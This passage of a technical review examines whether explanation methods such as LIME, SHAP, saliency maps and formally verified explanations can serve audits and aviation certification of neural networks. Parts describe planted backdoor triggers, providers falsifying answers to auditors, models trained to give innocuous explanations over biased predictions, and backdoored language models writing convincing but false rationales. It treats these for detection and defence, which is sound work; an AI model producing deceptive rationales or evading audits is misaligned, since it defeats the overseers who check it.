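Günther and colleagues conclude that current methods are unsuitable for auditing and regulation unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. A later paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation with information about its robustness and validity and instructions for interpreting it. The paper demonstrates such cards for SHAP and counterfactual explanations. An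 applicant could use a card to state the region in which an explanation holds, which would give the certifier a definite claim to check. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries needed for such a check.

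## Whether an auditor can check that an explanation is true

If an explanation comes with a region of inputs where it is supposed to hold, an auditor can test it against the model's decisions on other inputs in that region. How much the test establishes depends on whether the auditor has only a record of decisions and explanations, or has the model itself, a cryptographic proof, or a mathematical proof about the network's output.

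### Comparing explanations with decisions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied an auditor with very little access. In their example, a company screens job applicants with a confidential model and gives each applicant a decision and an explanation. A regulator or a group of applicants pools these records and checks whether the explanations agree with the decisions.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat the explanation of an input $x$ as a region $R_x$ around it and a simple rule $g_x$ that should reproduce the model's decisions there. An anchor such as "income above €30,000 and no late payments" fits this description, because it defines a region and implies the same decision everywhere in it. Gradients and LIME fit more loosely, as linear rules for a small region that nobody states. The local loss is the share of real cases in the region that the rule gets wrong:

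$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

To find out how many explanations have a local loss above a tolerance such as 10%, the auditor needs cases that fall inside the regions those explanations cover. If a region covers one applicant in 1,000, the auditor needs about 100,000 records to see 100 cases in it.

The number of records an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the data in the smallest region. With too few records, any auditing procedure has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some model and set of explanations. Pooling rough estimates from many regions does not avoid this, because in the models that the proof constructs, the auditor learns nothing from a region until the records include a minimum number of cases from it.

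The region where a local explanation applies can be extremely small when inputs have many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with data on three concentric spheres of nearly equal radius, where the model accepts points on the inner and outer spheres and rejects those on the middle one. For any ball around a point on the outer sphere and any linear rule for that ball, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 30 features, that limit is about one case in 70 trillion.

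Real photographs do not lie on spheres, so the argument for image methods is informal. It is that a saliency map is so specific to one photograph that its linear rule would work for hardly any other natural photograph, which is plausible but not based on measurement. The prospects for auditing are better on tabular data with few features, since the Anchors software is designed to look for large regions. SHAP does not fit the framework because it specifies neither a region nor a rule, so an auditor has no prediction to compare with the decisions.

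An explanation must agree with a classifier's recorded decisions before an auditor can trust it, but agreement is not enough. If every wolf in the records stands in snow and no other animal does, the rule "an animal shaped like this is a wolf" agrees with every decision of a classifier that looks only at the snow.

### Access to the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see a more powerful auditor as the only way forward, and a certifier can require the access such an auditor needs. Their lower bound applies to an auditor who has to wait for cases to fall into a region, but a certifier who can query the model can create inputs there. If the rule is right on all 300 random inputs from the region, the certifier can be about 95% confident that the rule is wrong on less than 1% of such inputs, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. The number of inputs needed does not grow with the number of features.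 The difficulty is drawing inputs that resemble those the system will receive.

A certifier who holds the weights can also compute gradients, run the weight-randomisation test and choose the baseline and background data. These steps show that the attribution comes from the model the certifier holds and that the applicant did not choose the settings. The certifier still has to confirm that this is the model in service.

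If the applicant delivers the network as a file, the certifier can check that it matches the installed file by comparing their cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file is altered in any way. If engineers converted the network for the aircraft computer, the hashes will differ, and the certifier should compute the explanations on the converted version.

A provider that runs the model on its own servers can show the auditor one set of answers and its customers another. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report of similar behavior in Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what they returned. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements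 than users did.

Falsifying a few answers can be enough. Suppose an auditor compares the approval rates of two groups, and the provider's true gap $d$ exceeds the permitted gap $\varepsilon$. If the smaller group has $n_{\min}$ members in the audit, the provider has to change at least

$$(|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

answers. With 400 queries, two equal groups and an excess of one percentage point, this comes to two answers.

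The auditor can include verification queries to which it already knows the deployed model's answers, for instance because it has used the public service as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes $m$ of $n$ answers and cannot recognise the $k$ verification queries, the probability of catching it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

With two changed answers among 400 and 20 verification queries, that is only about 10%.

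Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the provider must answer a much larger set of queries without knowing which ones the auditor will use. The provider first sends a digest that fixes all its answers. The auditor then reads a secret selection of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading database entries without revealing which ones. Godinot and colleagues prove that hiding the same gap now takes substantially more false answers, so the verification queries are more likely to expose the provider. The provider does not have to change its model or how it runs the model.

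This guarantees that the provider fixed its answers before it could know which ones mattered. The evidence that those answers came from the deployed model is statistical and depends on the verification queries. The protocol cannot stop a provider from replacing the model after the audit. It also would not expose the two-rule classifier that makes LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations, because that classifier returns the same output for the same input, whoever submits it.

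### Proving the calculation

Some companies seeking certification will refuse to hand over their weights. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check LIME explanations while the weights stay secret. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that reveals nothing about the weights but that the company cannot later match to different ones. With each decision and explanation, it then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the recipient verify that the company ran the stated calculation on the committed weights without learning anything more about them.

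The proof covers every step of LIME. The company and the recipient each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the altered copies, so the company cannot rerun LIME until it gets a result it likes. The proof then shows that the committed model scored those copies.

Proving the whole search for the best linear fit would be expensive, so Yadav and colleagues prove only that the reported coefficients $w$ are close to the best ones. Let $\ell(w)$ be the error that LIME minimises, including its penalty, and $\ell^*$ its lowest possible value. A related problem, called the dual, supplies numbers $g$ that never exceed $\ell^*$. If the company can present a $g$ with

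$$\ell(w) - g \leq \epsilon$$

then $\ell(w)$ is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum, and the recipient does not need to know how the company found $w$.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three sets of financial and census records, with 300 altered copies per explanation. Generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than about 13 kilobytes. A variant that first searches for a nearby input with the opposite decision, and explains the model there, took almost five minutes. Rounding the neural networks' weights for the proof system reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, so these results would not carry over to an image network with millions of weights.

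ExpProof proves that a LIME explanation was calculated correctly, but not that LIME is faithful to the model. Yadav and colleagues state that it cannot prevent a company from training a model to give innocuous explanations alongside biased predictions. They suggest that a zero-knowledge proof of training could address this by showing that the company did not add a penalty on the explanations.

A certifier that holds the weights gains little from such a proof, because it can run LIME itself. The commitment may be more useful after approval. If the certifier records it, a customer can later check whether a particular decision came from the approved weights, which would expose a provider that has replaced the model.

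### Explanations with a proof

Formal verification can prove a statement about a network's outputs for infinitely many inputs. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use it to find a set $A$ of features that guarantees the output. If the features in $A$ keep their values and every other feature changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the output cannot change by more than a tolerance $\delta$:

$$x'_A = x_A \;\text{ and }\; |x'_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon \text{ for all } i \notin A \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; |f(x') - f(x)| \leq \delta$$

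For a classifier, the condition is that the predicted class stays the same.

VeriX starts with every feature fixed and goes through them one at a time. It uses a verification program to check whether the output could change if the current feature varied together with all those already released. If the program proves that the output cannot change, VeriX releases the feature. Otherwise the feature stays in the explanation, and the program usually supplies an altered input that changes the output.

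Suppose a detector reports a helicopter when its score, $0.6\max(\text{rotor}, \text{tail boom}) + 0.4\,\text{skids}$, exceeds 0.5, and each of the three fully visible parts may fade completely. VeriX can release the skids and then the tail boom, because the rotor alone keeps the score at 0.6 or more. It cannot also release the rotor, so the explanation is "rotor". If VeriX takes the rotor first, the explanation becomes "tail boom". An applicant who sets the order can therefore choose between two correct explanations, neither of which contains an unnecessary feature.

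VeriX exposes the rippled detector's reliance on the blurred sky, which the gradient does not show, if both features may vary over their full range. It can leave the shape out of its explanation, because varying the shape never moves the score by more than 0.02, but it has to keep the sky. For a detector that relies on the shape, it keeps the shape instead. If each feature may change by only 5%, however, neither detector's decision can change, and VeriX returns an empty explanation for both.

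### Aircraft taxiing and other tests

Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that uses pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. They reduced each picture to 27 by 54 grey pixels, and the network had hidden layers of only 20 and 10 units. Its average error was 0.82 metres. When each pixel could change by up to 5%, the explanations mostly marked the centreline and the outline of a more distant line. In some pictures they also marked an area at the bottom middle, which Wu and colleagues say the network uses to detect whether the centreline is there.

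VeriX guarantees that such changes keep the estimate within the chosen tolerance of the network's original estimate, but not that the original estimate was close to the aircraft's true position. It explains wrong outputs in the same way as right ones.

Explanations without a proof often fail this standard. Wu and colleagues kept the segments that Anchors had marked as sufficient and replaced the rest of each image with parts of other images. Only 37 of 100 explanations for handwritten digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs held through all 1,000 replacements per image. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) instead used a verifier to check Anchors' explanations under small changes. The explanations were sufficient in 25% of cases for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for CIFAR-10.

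### What a person can learn from the proof

A proved explanation is informative in Günther and colleagues' sense because it covers a neighbourhood, not just one point. But the neighbourhood may not contain the changes that concern a certifier. For example, making each pixel of the sky up to 5% brighter or darker does not turn a blurred sky into a sharp one. A larger $\varepsilon$ covers more changes, but VeriX can then release fewer pixels. For one handwritten zero, VeriX could release every pixel when $\varepsilon$ was 1%, but the set it had to keep grew steadily as Wu and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ to 100%.

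The explanations are also large. They averaged 181 of 784 pixels for digits when VeriX allowed perturbations of up to 5%, and 357 of 1,024 for traffic signs at a limit of only 0.5%. When VeriX checked the pixels in random order instead of starting with the least sensitive, the average for digits rose to 294.

For digits, many of the marked pixels were scattered across the black background. Wu and colleagues found that the network has to check that certain pixels are not white to rule out other digits. For a handwritten "1", some background pixels exclude an "8" and others a "5" or a "2". So the explanation may be faithful, but a person who sees 181 scattered dots cannot tell which patterns the network uses or whether they are sensible. The proof also does not show that the released pixels are unimportant in general. In the helicopter example, VeriX releases the tail boom only because the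 rotor stays in place.

A certifier can test a specific claim without finding the smallest set. To test the claim that changes to the background cannot alter a detection, it can fix every pixel of the helicopter, let all the others vary and run the verification program once. If the program proves that no such change alters the detection, the claim holds for that image and that $\varepsilon$. A counterexample refutes it. The result is easy to interpret because the certifier chose the regions.

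### Run times and network sizes

VeriX must call the verification program once per pixel, and the calls become slow for larger networks. Wu and colleagues also timed it on other networks for the taxiing pictures, with changes of up to 3%. Each explanation took just under two minutes for a network with two hidden layers of ten units, and almost two and a half hours for a small convolutional network.

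Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a faster version, VeriX+, in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It tries to release batches of pixels at once and uses bounds on the network's output to choose a better order. The table compares average results for small convolutional networks, excluding images for which no permitted change could alter the output.

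| Images | Permitted change | VeriX: pixels kept | VeriX: time | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5% | 106 of 784 | 439 s | 101 of 784 | 42 s |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 569 of 1,024 | 1,898 s | 356 of 1,024 | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 665 of 1,024 | 1,617 s | 554 of 1,024 | 371 s |

Even the improved explanations for CIFAR-10 contain more than half of the image. But their size can be useful even if nobody looks at the pixels. For a fully connected digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. Explanation size also distinguished digits from traffic signs given to a digit network, scoring 98% where guessing would score 50%. Wu, Li and colleagues left for future work the question of how useful the explanations are to people.

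Larger networks require approximations. A verifier can compute conservative bounds on the output and keep a pixel in the explanation whenever the bounds are too loose to determine whether it can be left out. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation grows, from 181 to 331 pixels in the digit experiment. With this approach, VeriX took just under two and a half hours per image on a traffic-sign network with about 106,000 rectifiers.

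Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose output range always contains the original network's output. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. They then split the merged neurons step by step to shrink the explanation. This reduced the average time to compute an explanation for traffic-sign images from 6.5 hours to 2.8 hours.

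*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from Airbus, releases many pixels at once without a fixed order. It adds up bounds on the worst effect of the whole group. Checking each pixel separately would not be enough, because two features, such as the rotor and the tail boom, may each be dispensable only while the other is present. FAME produced the first such explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, although they may include pixels that an exact method would release.

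A different approach expresses the explanation as a logical formula, which can describe relations between features as well as fixed values. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, make these formulas easier to find by fixing some internal neurons as active or inactive, according to their state for the explained input. This works on deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle. But Kolárik and colleagues describe the formulas as large and complex, so a person needs another program to visualise them.

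These methods are still far from working on the networks that an applicant might want to certify. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) tests what it calls complex architectures, including a small ResNet, but on handwritten digits. A colour image 224 pixels wide has about 34 times as many pixels as a taxiing picture, and each check would involve a much larger network. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) acknowledges that verification does "not yet scale to state-of-the-art models", and avoids much of the difficulty by explaining models that add up the outputs of one small network per feature. An applicant would have to choose this kind of model at the design stage. The paper also warns that verifiers often work with numerical tolerances and time limits, so a certifier would need to examine the verifier as well as the network.

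### Reasons written by language models

When a language model gives a reason for its own answer, that reason is more output from the same model rather than the result of a separate method, so neither the weights nor a formula determines what would make it correct. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied language models that classify texts and return a short rationale or quotation with each label. They warn against treating these explanations as "certificates of correctness", because a rationale can be fluent and plausible without reflecting the cause of the prediction.

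Liu and Zou use the rationales to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model choose an attacker's label. Their test measures how closely the rationale matches the wording of the input and flags a case when the match is unusually weak compared with 256 clean examples. It outperformed every other detector they compared on two seven-billion-parameter models, five datasets and four common types of attack.

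Those attackers had manipulated only the labels. When an attacker also trained the model to write convincing rationales, Liu and Zou added further checks, such as asking the model to classify the quoted passage alone and then the text without it. If the label stays the same without the passage that supposedly justified it, the stated reason is doubtful. The extra checks improved detection but did not fully solve the problem, so a certifier cannot rely on them against a developer who trains the model's reasons along with its answers.

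## What explanations can and cannot support in a certification file

An applicant might include explanations in a certification file to show that unintended behaviour is absent, find defects before approval, help investigate a failure, or inform an operator such as a pilot. An explanation must meet very different requirements for each of these uses.

To show that a model has no defects, explanations would have to look different for almost every defective model than for a sound one, even when nobody has thought of the defect. They would also have to support conclusions about inputs for which nobody has generated an explanation. Finding defects is easier because engineers can test each suspected defect directly, so a method that is often wrong can still be worth running if it regularly points to real defects.

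An investigator examining a known failure on a known input needs plausible causes to test, while an operator needs help deciding, perhaps within seconds, whether to trust one output.

Most of the experimental evidence concerns finding defects. Researchers plant a known defect in a model and check whether it can be detected from the explanations, either by people or with similarity measures.

### Planted shortcuts

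Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs on composite pictures, with every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

The maps from all 15 attribution methods tested, including LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient, reflected this. The team compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the background. When the ideal map also accounted for how the network responded to the background alone, the average SSIM was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means the maps are identical.

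People made less use of the maps than you would expect from these numbers. In the same study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

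Most participants noticed that the maps of the model with the shortcut did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants more firmly rejected other defective models, such as one with random weights in its top layer, mainly because the predictions were wrong. A certifier would seldom have that clue, since a model that relies on a shortcut usually predicts correctly on data that contain the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know less about than dog breeds.

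The maps also gave little sign of which training labels were wrong. The team swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures and compared the maps of mislabelled pictures with maps from a network that had learned the correct labels. The similarity between them was between 0.73 and 0.99.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user does not know to look for. They trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For each task, they created a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

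To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network defective if more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for each signal. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
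|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, defective network | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, sound network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays, defective network | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays, sound network | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds, defective network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, sound network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they also gave it considerable weight when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of sound networks were slightly closer to the ideal than those of defective ones. So a user could not have inferred from a highlighted tag that the network depended on it.

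When the images contained no tag, the maps could not highlight it. For hand X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps of defective and sound networks had a similarity of 0.75. The other methods' maps were less similar, at 0.35 to 0.39, but a difference between two maps does not show which network is defective, and a certifier normally has only one network. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the four methods, even when the images contained it.

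The team then showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad, the team tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a user-defined concept, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median recommendations on the same 1-to-5 scale.

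| | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants who saw no explanation rated the defective model 4, while those who saw one rated it 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a certifier could not refuse approval on that basis. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the defective model.

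Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut if the user already suspects it. The user has to generate explanations for images that contain the suspected signal, and for the class the signal favours. However, a user who suspects the tag could also paste it into other images and see whether the predictions change, as the researchers did to confirm the defect. This test doesn't use post-hoc explanations, and it also works for the blurred background.

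*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation reveal unknown shortcuts, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some of them may be effective. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. An explanation can contain information that distinguishes defective models from sound ones even if a person can't recognise it.

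### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 by altering a small part of its training data. Each backdoor had its own trigger. Pasting a smiley emoji into a picture made the network classify it as a bullfrog 96% of the time. When a picture already contained a fork, the network classified it as a cicada 31% of the time. Other triggers changed the style of the whole image, for example by giving it the texture of elephant skin. Planting all 12 backdoors lowered the network's accuracy on normal images by 2.9 percentage points.

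The team tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a pasted trigger, an advantage a certifier would not have. They measured how well each method's attribution map matched the trigger's location, and most methods struggled to do better than an edge detector.

They also tested nine methods that synthesise or select images to show what drives a chosen output. These methods can therefore reveal a trigger that is absent from the available data. For each method, 100 people saw its images and picked the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people who saw images from a single method were right no more than half the time, whichever method it was. None of the methods worked for triggers that changed an image's style.

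Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, give the best earlier result as 49%. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, about 42% of participants recognised it:

$$\frac{0.49 - 0.125}{1 - 0.125} \approx 0.42$$

This overstates what a certifier could expect in one respect, because the participants knew that there was a trigger and chose from options that included the right answer. The surveys included no sound network, so they give no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, which may make them easier to find than real defects. But because they used only 12 triggers and one form of survey, they do not regard failure on the test as strong evidence that a method is useless.

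The competition produced better results. One entry, by Yun and colleagues, set a new record on the 12 known triggers. Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) using any method. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon.

Both fully successful entries compared the network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, listed concepts that affected the altered network's score for a class but not an ordinary ImageNet network's. Triggers based on style were still hard to find. Few certifiers have a clean version of the applicant's model. If the shortcut is in the applicant's data, a second network trained on that data would probably learn it too. A certifier would then need a network trained on independently collected data, which is expensive but may be possible for common tasks such as detecting aircraft.

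*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports a higher success rate with sound recordings. Its method looks for concepts that recur across many explanations, so it does not depend on any single one. The researchers planted five misleading correlations in the training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four and detected the other, the sound of wind, but described it only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for the classifiers without a shortcut.

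This is encouraging, but four cases are too few to support a detection rate. A method that detects only half of all shortcuts would still detect all four about 6% of the time.

### Shortcuts found in practice

Explanations have also exposed shortcuts outside such tests. The best-known case, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, is less typical than it seems, because Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow. The case shows that LIME can reveal a visible shortcut, but one the researchers already knew was there.

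Chest X-ray models have learned shortcuts that nobody planted. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that detect COVID-19. Saliency maps highlighted regions outside the lungs, including the text markers that distinguish the left and right sides of the body. The networks also performed worse on images from other hospitals, which is independent evidence that they had learned features of the data source as well as the disease. A certifier with only test results from the original source would have seen a highly accurate system.

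The maps helped here because the shortcut was visible and a reader with medical knowledge could tell that a text marker is not a symptom. Other shortcuts have no obvious location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Badgeley and colleagues in which a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect contrast or noise across the whole image, so a map that highlights the hip would look reassuring even if the network were responding to the scanner's noise there.

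These successes do not show how often explanations find defects, because researchers rarely hear about the shortcuts that explanations missed. Casper and colleagues remark that interpretability tools have identified previously unknown defects in comparatively few cases.

Engineers can sometimes find a learned shortcut by checking the data, without using an explanation. Cima and colleagues recount an engineering folk tale about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the time of day instead of tanks. If the system has to work at any hour, the training data should include pictures with and without tanks from every time of day, and counting them would have revealed the gap. But someone must first have listed time of day as a relevant condition, and an explanation can suggest conditions missing from that list.

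### Why a clean result is worth less than a flag

Suppose engineers examine explanations of 1,000 models, 100 of which are defective, and flag 60% of the defective models and 20% of the sound ones as suspicious. These figures are invented because none of the experiments provides both rates for models like an applicant's.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 60 | 40 | 100 |
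| Sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |

If the engineers do not flag a model, the probability that it is defective falls from 10% to 40/760, or about 5%. They leave 80% of sound models and 40% of defective ones unflagged, so the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of soundness. A flag raises the probability of a defect to 60/240, or 25%.

Neither result settles whether a model is defective, but a flag gives the engineers something more specific to test. If the map highlights the sky behind a helicopter, they can replace the sky and see whether the detection changes. Suppose this test confirms 95% of the real defects and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. It would confirm about 57 defective models and 2 sound ones, so a model that fails both checks has about a 97% chance of being defective. That conclusion rests mainly on the direct test, and it would hold even if nobody could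 explain why the map had highlighted the sky.

An explanation that shows no sign of a defect gives the certifier nothing specific to test. The certifier could ask for more explanations, but explanations of the same model by the same method are far from independent. If a network responds to scanner noise and its map highlights the hip on one X-ray, the map will probably also highlight the hip on the next hundred X-rays. Seven clean explanations would reduce the probability of a defect from 10% to below 0.1% if each one independently halved the odds, but those explanations can't be counted as independent evidence.

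An applicant's influence over the explanations also harms clean results more than flags. Suppose the applicant chooses images, settings and models in a way that removes nine tenths of all flags, so that only 6% of defective models and 2% of sound ones still receive one. A clean result now has a ratio of

$$\frac{0.98}{0.94} \approx 1.04$$

and leaves the probability of a defect at 9.6%, almost where it began. A flag still has a ratio of 3 and raises the probability to 25%. There are far fewer flags, but the certifier can take the remaining ones as seriously as before.

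If the applicant manipulates only defective models, a clean result can count slightly against a model. For example, if 5% of defective models and 20% of sound ones receive a flag, a clean result is about 0.84 times as likely for a sound model as for a defective one (80% divided by 95%). A file in which every map looks perfect should therefore not reassure a certifier who does not know how the applicant obtained the maps.

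Whether looking for flags is worthwhile depends on how much work the false alarms create. In the original example, engineers investigate three sound models for every defective one they find. That is manageable if each investigation means editing a few photographs, but much harder to justify if it means arranging new test flights. The search would also leave 40 defective models unflagged, so it can help improve a system, but it cannot show that no defect remains.

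### After a failure and during use

An explanation can be more useful to an accident investigator than to a certifier because the investigator does not need it to represent the model's behaviour in general. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly triangular, cone-like part. They present this as the kind of unwanted relationship that explanations can help identify.

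A map that highlighted the cone's outline would suggest this cause but not prove it. The investigator could test the idea by changing the cone's shape while keeping its colour and position, or by covering the triangular part in pictures of real R66 helicopters. If the detections did not change, the investigator would have to look for another cause. An unfaithful map would therefore waste some time but need not lead to a wrong finding.

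Statistical assurance does not explain why a detector fails. If an applicant has shown that a detector fails on fewer than one image in 10,000, a single failure is compatible with that claim. Cima and colleagues point out that explanations can help engineers understand such failures instead of merely counting them within the permitted rate. If the cause is systematic, for example if the detector is confused by every cone at an airfield, the failures will occur together and may exceed the permitted rate there.

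Investigators should still not rely on how a map looks. Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for Fashion-MNIST clothing images using networks trained for other tasks, such as distinguishing birds from dogs. The gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70 to those from the correct network, although the rank correlation between the attributions was close to zero. An investigator who judged a map only by its appearance might therefore not notice that the network had received a type of input it was not trained on.

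The applicant could prepare for such investigations by preserving the exact weights and the version of the explanation software in the certification file, and by designing the system to record the inputs that led to its outputs. Without these, an investigator would have to explain a different network or a reconstructed image, and gradient maps in particular can change with differences too small to see.

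Operators have less time and usually less expertise in machine learning. Cima and colleagues note that an explanation for a pilot in flight has to be simpler than one for a regulator, and therefore less detailed. EASA warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. An explanation that makes every output more convincing would increase trust in wrong outputs as well as right ones.

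The relevant evidence is therefore an experiment with operators. The applicant would give pilots a mixture of correct and incorrect outputs, with and without explanations, and measure whether the explanations help them accept the correct outputs and reject the incorrect ones. The ratings that Adebayo and colleagues collected are a reason not to assume a benefit, but they do not replace this experiment, because the participants judged whole models without time pressure. If pilots did make better decisions with explanations, the explanations would have served their purpose, at least under the conditions tested, even if their faithfulness remained uncertain.

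### What aviation bodies have said

Cima and colleagues regard explanations as an aid to learning assurance. The statistical guarantees of learning assurance assume that the training and test data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. Explanations can help check this assumption by revealing that a network uses a feature of the data that will not carry over to service. The report says that feature visualisations do not guarantee correct behaviour but may uncover faulty behaviour.

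They also warn that if engineers apply explanation methods without precise requirements, the results may provide no argument for trusting the system, or may create "an incorrect sense of additional confidence". They mention confirmation bias, people's tendency to notice what supports their existing beliefs. An engineer who expects a detector to use the rotor will find a bright patch near the rotor convincing and may ignore a similar patch in the sky.

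One of their formulations relies on explanations more than this evidence justifies. They compare the methods to a statistical test that aims to gather enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that the model uses the data wrongly. Rejecting it would require clean results to be much more likely for sound models than for defective ones. The planted shortcuts and triggers give little reason to expect this. Their own examples, such as a network that recognises helicopters by a brand logo, all involve finding a fault.

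The 2021 white paper by Delseny and colleagues, from the certification working group of the French-Canadian DEEL project, identifies the lack of evidence that explanations are correct as a gap that comes before any of these uses. In conventional certification, engineers similarly need grounds to trust a tool if they rely on its output without checking it.

EASA stated this principle for AI-based tools in September 2026. A tool may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning would apply to saliency maps, although EASA was not writing about them. Engineers who directly test every suspected defect that a map flags need little assurance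 about the method that produced the map. An applicant who offers clean maps as evidence that there are no defects is relying on unverified output and should have to show how often the method misses one.

EASA describes NPA 2025-07, its regulatory proposal of November 2025, as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring this general framework into the rules for each field of aviation. EUROCAE and SAE International, two standards bodies, have also drafted ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for developing aviation products that use machine learning.

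The September paper gives some indication of the role EASA intends for explanations. It includes explainability in the evidence authorities should consider, and says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. But it puts evidence that a system performs its function safely under a separate theme, AI assurance, which covers requirements, data, verification and robustness tests. Its list of questions for applicants puts explanations under the human role, next to alerts and training, and puts validation evidence and details of the data under safety and assurance.

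That division fits the experimental results better than Issue 2 of the concept paper does. An applicant can still cite Issue 2 when submitting maps as evidence that unintended behaviour is absent. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a general technical specification, describes approaches that can meet the explainability objectives of different groups and gives guidance on when they apply. An applicant who follows this guidance still has to show that the chosen method detects defects in the kind of model under certification.

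### Using an interpretable model instead

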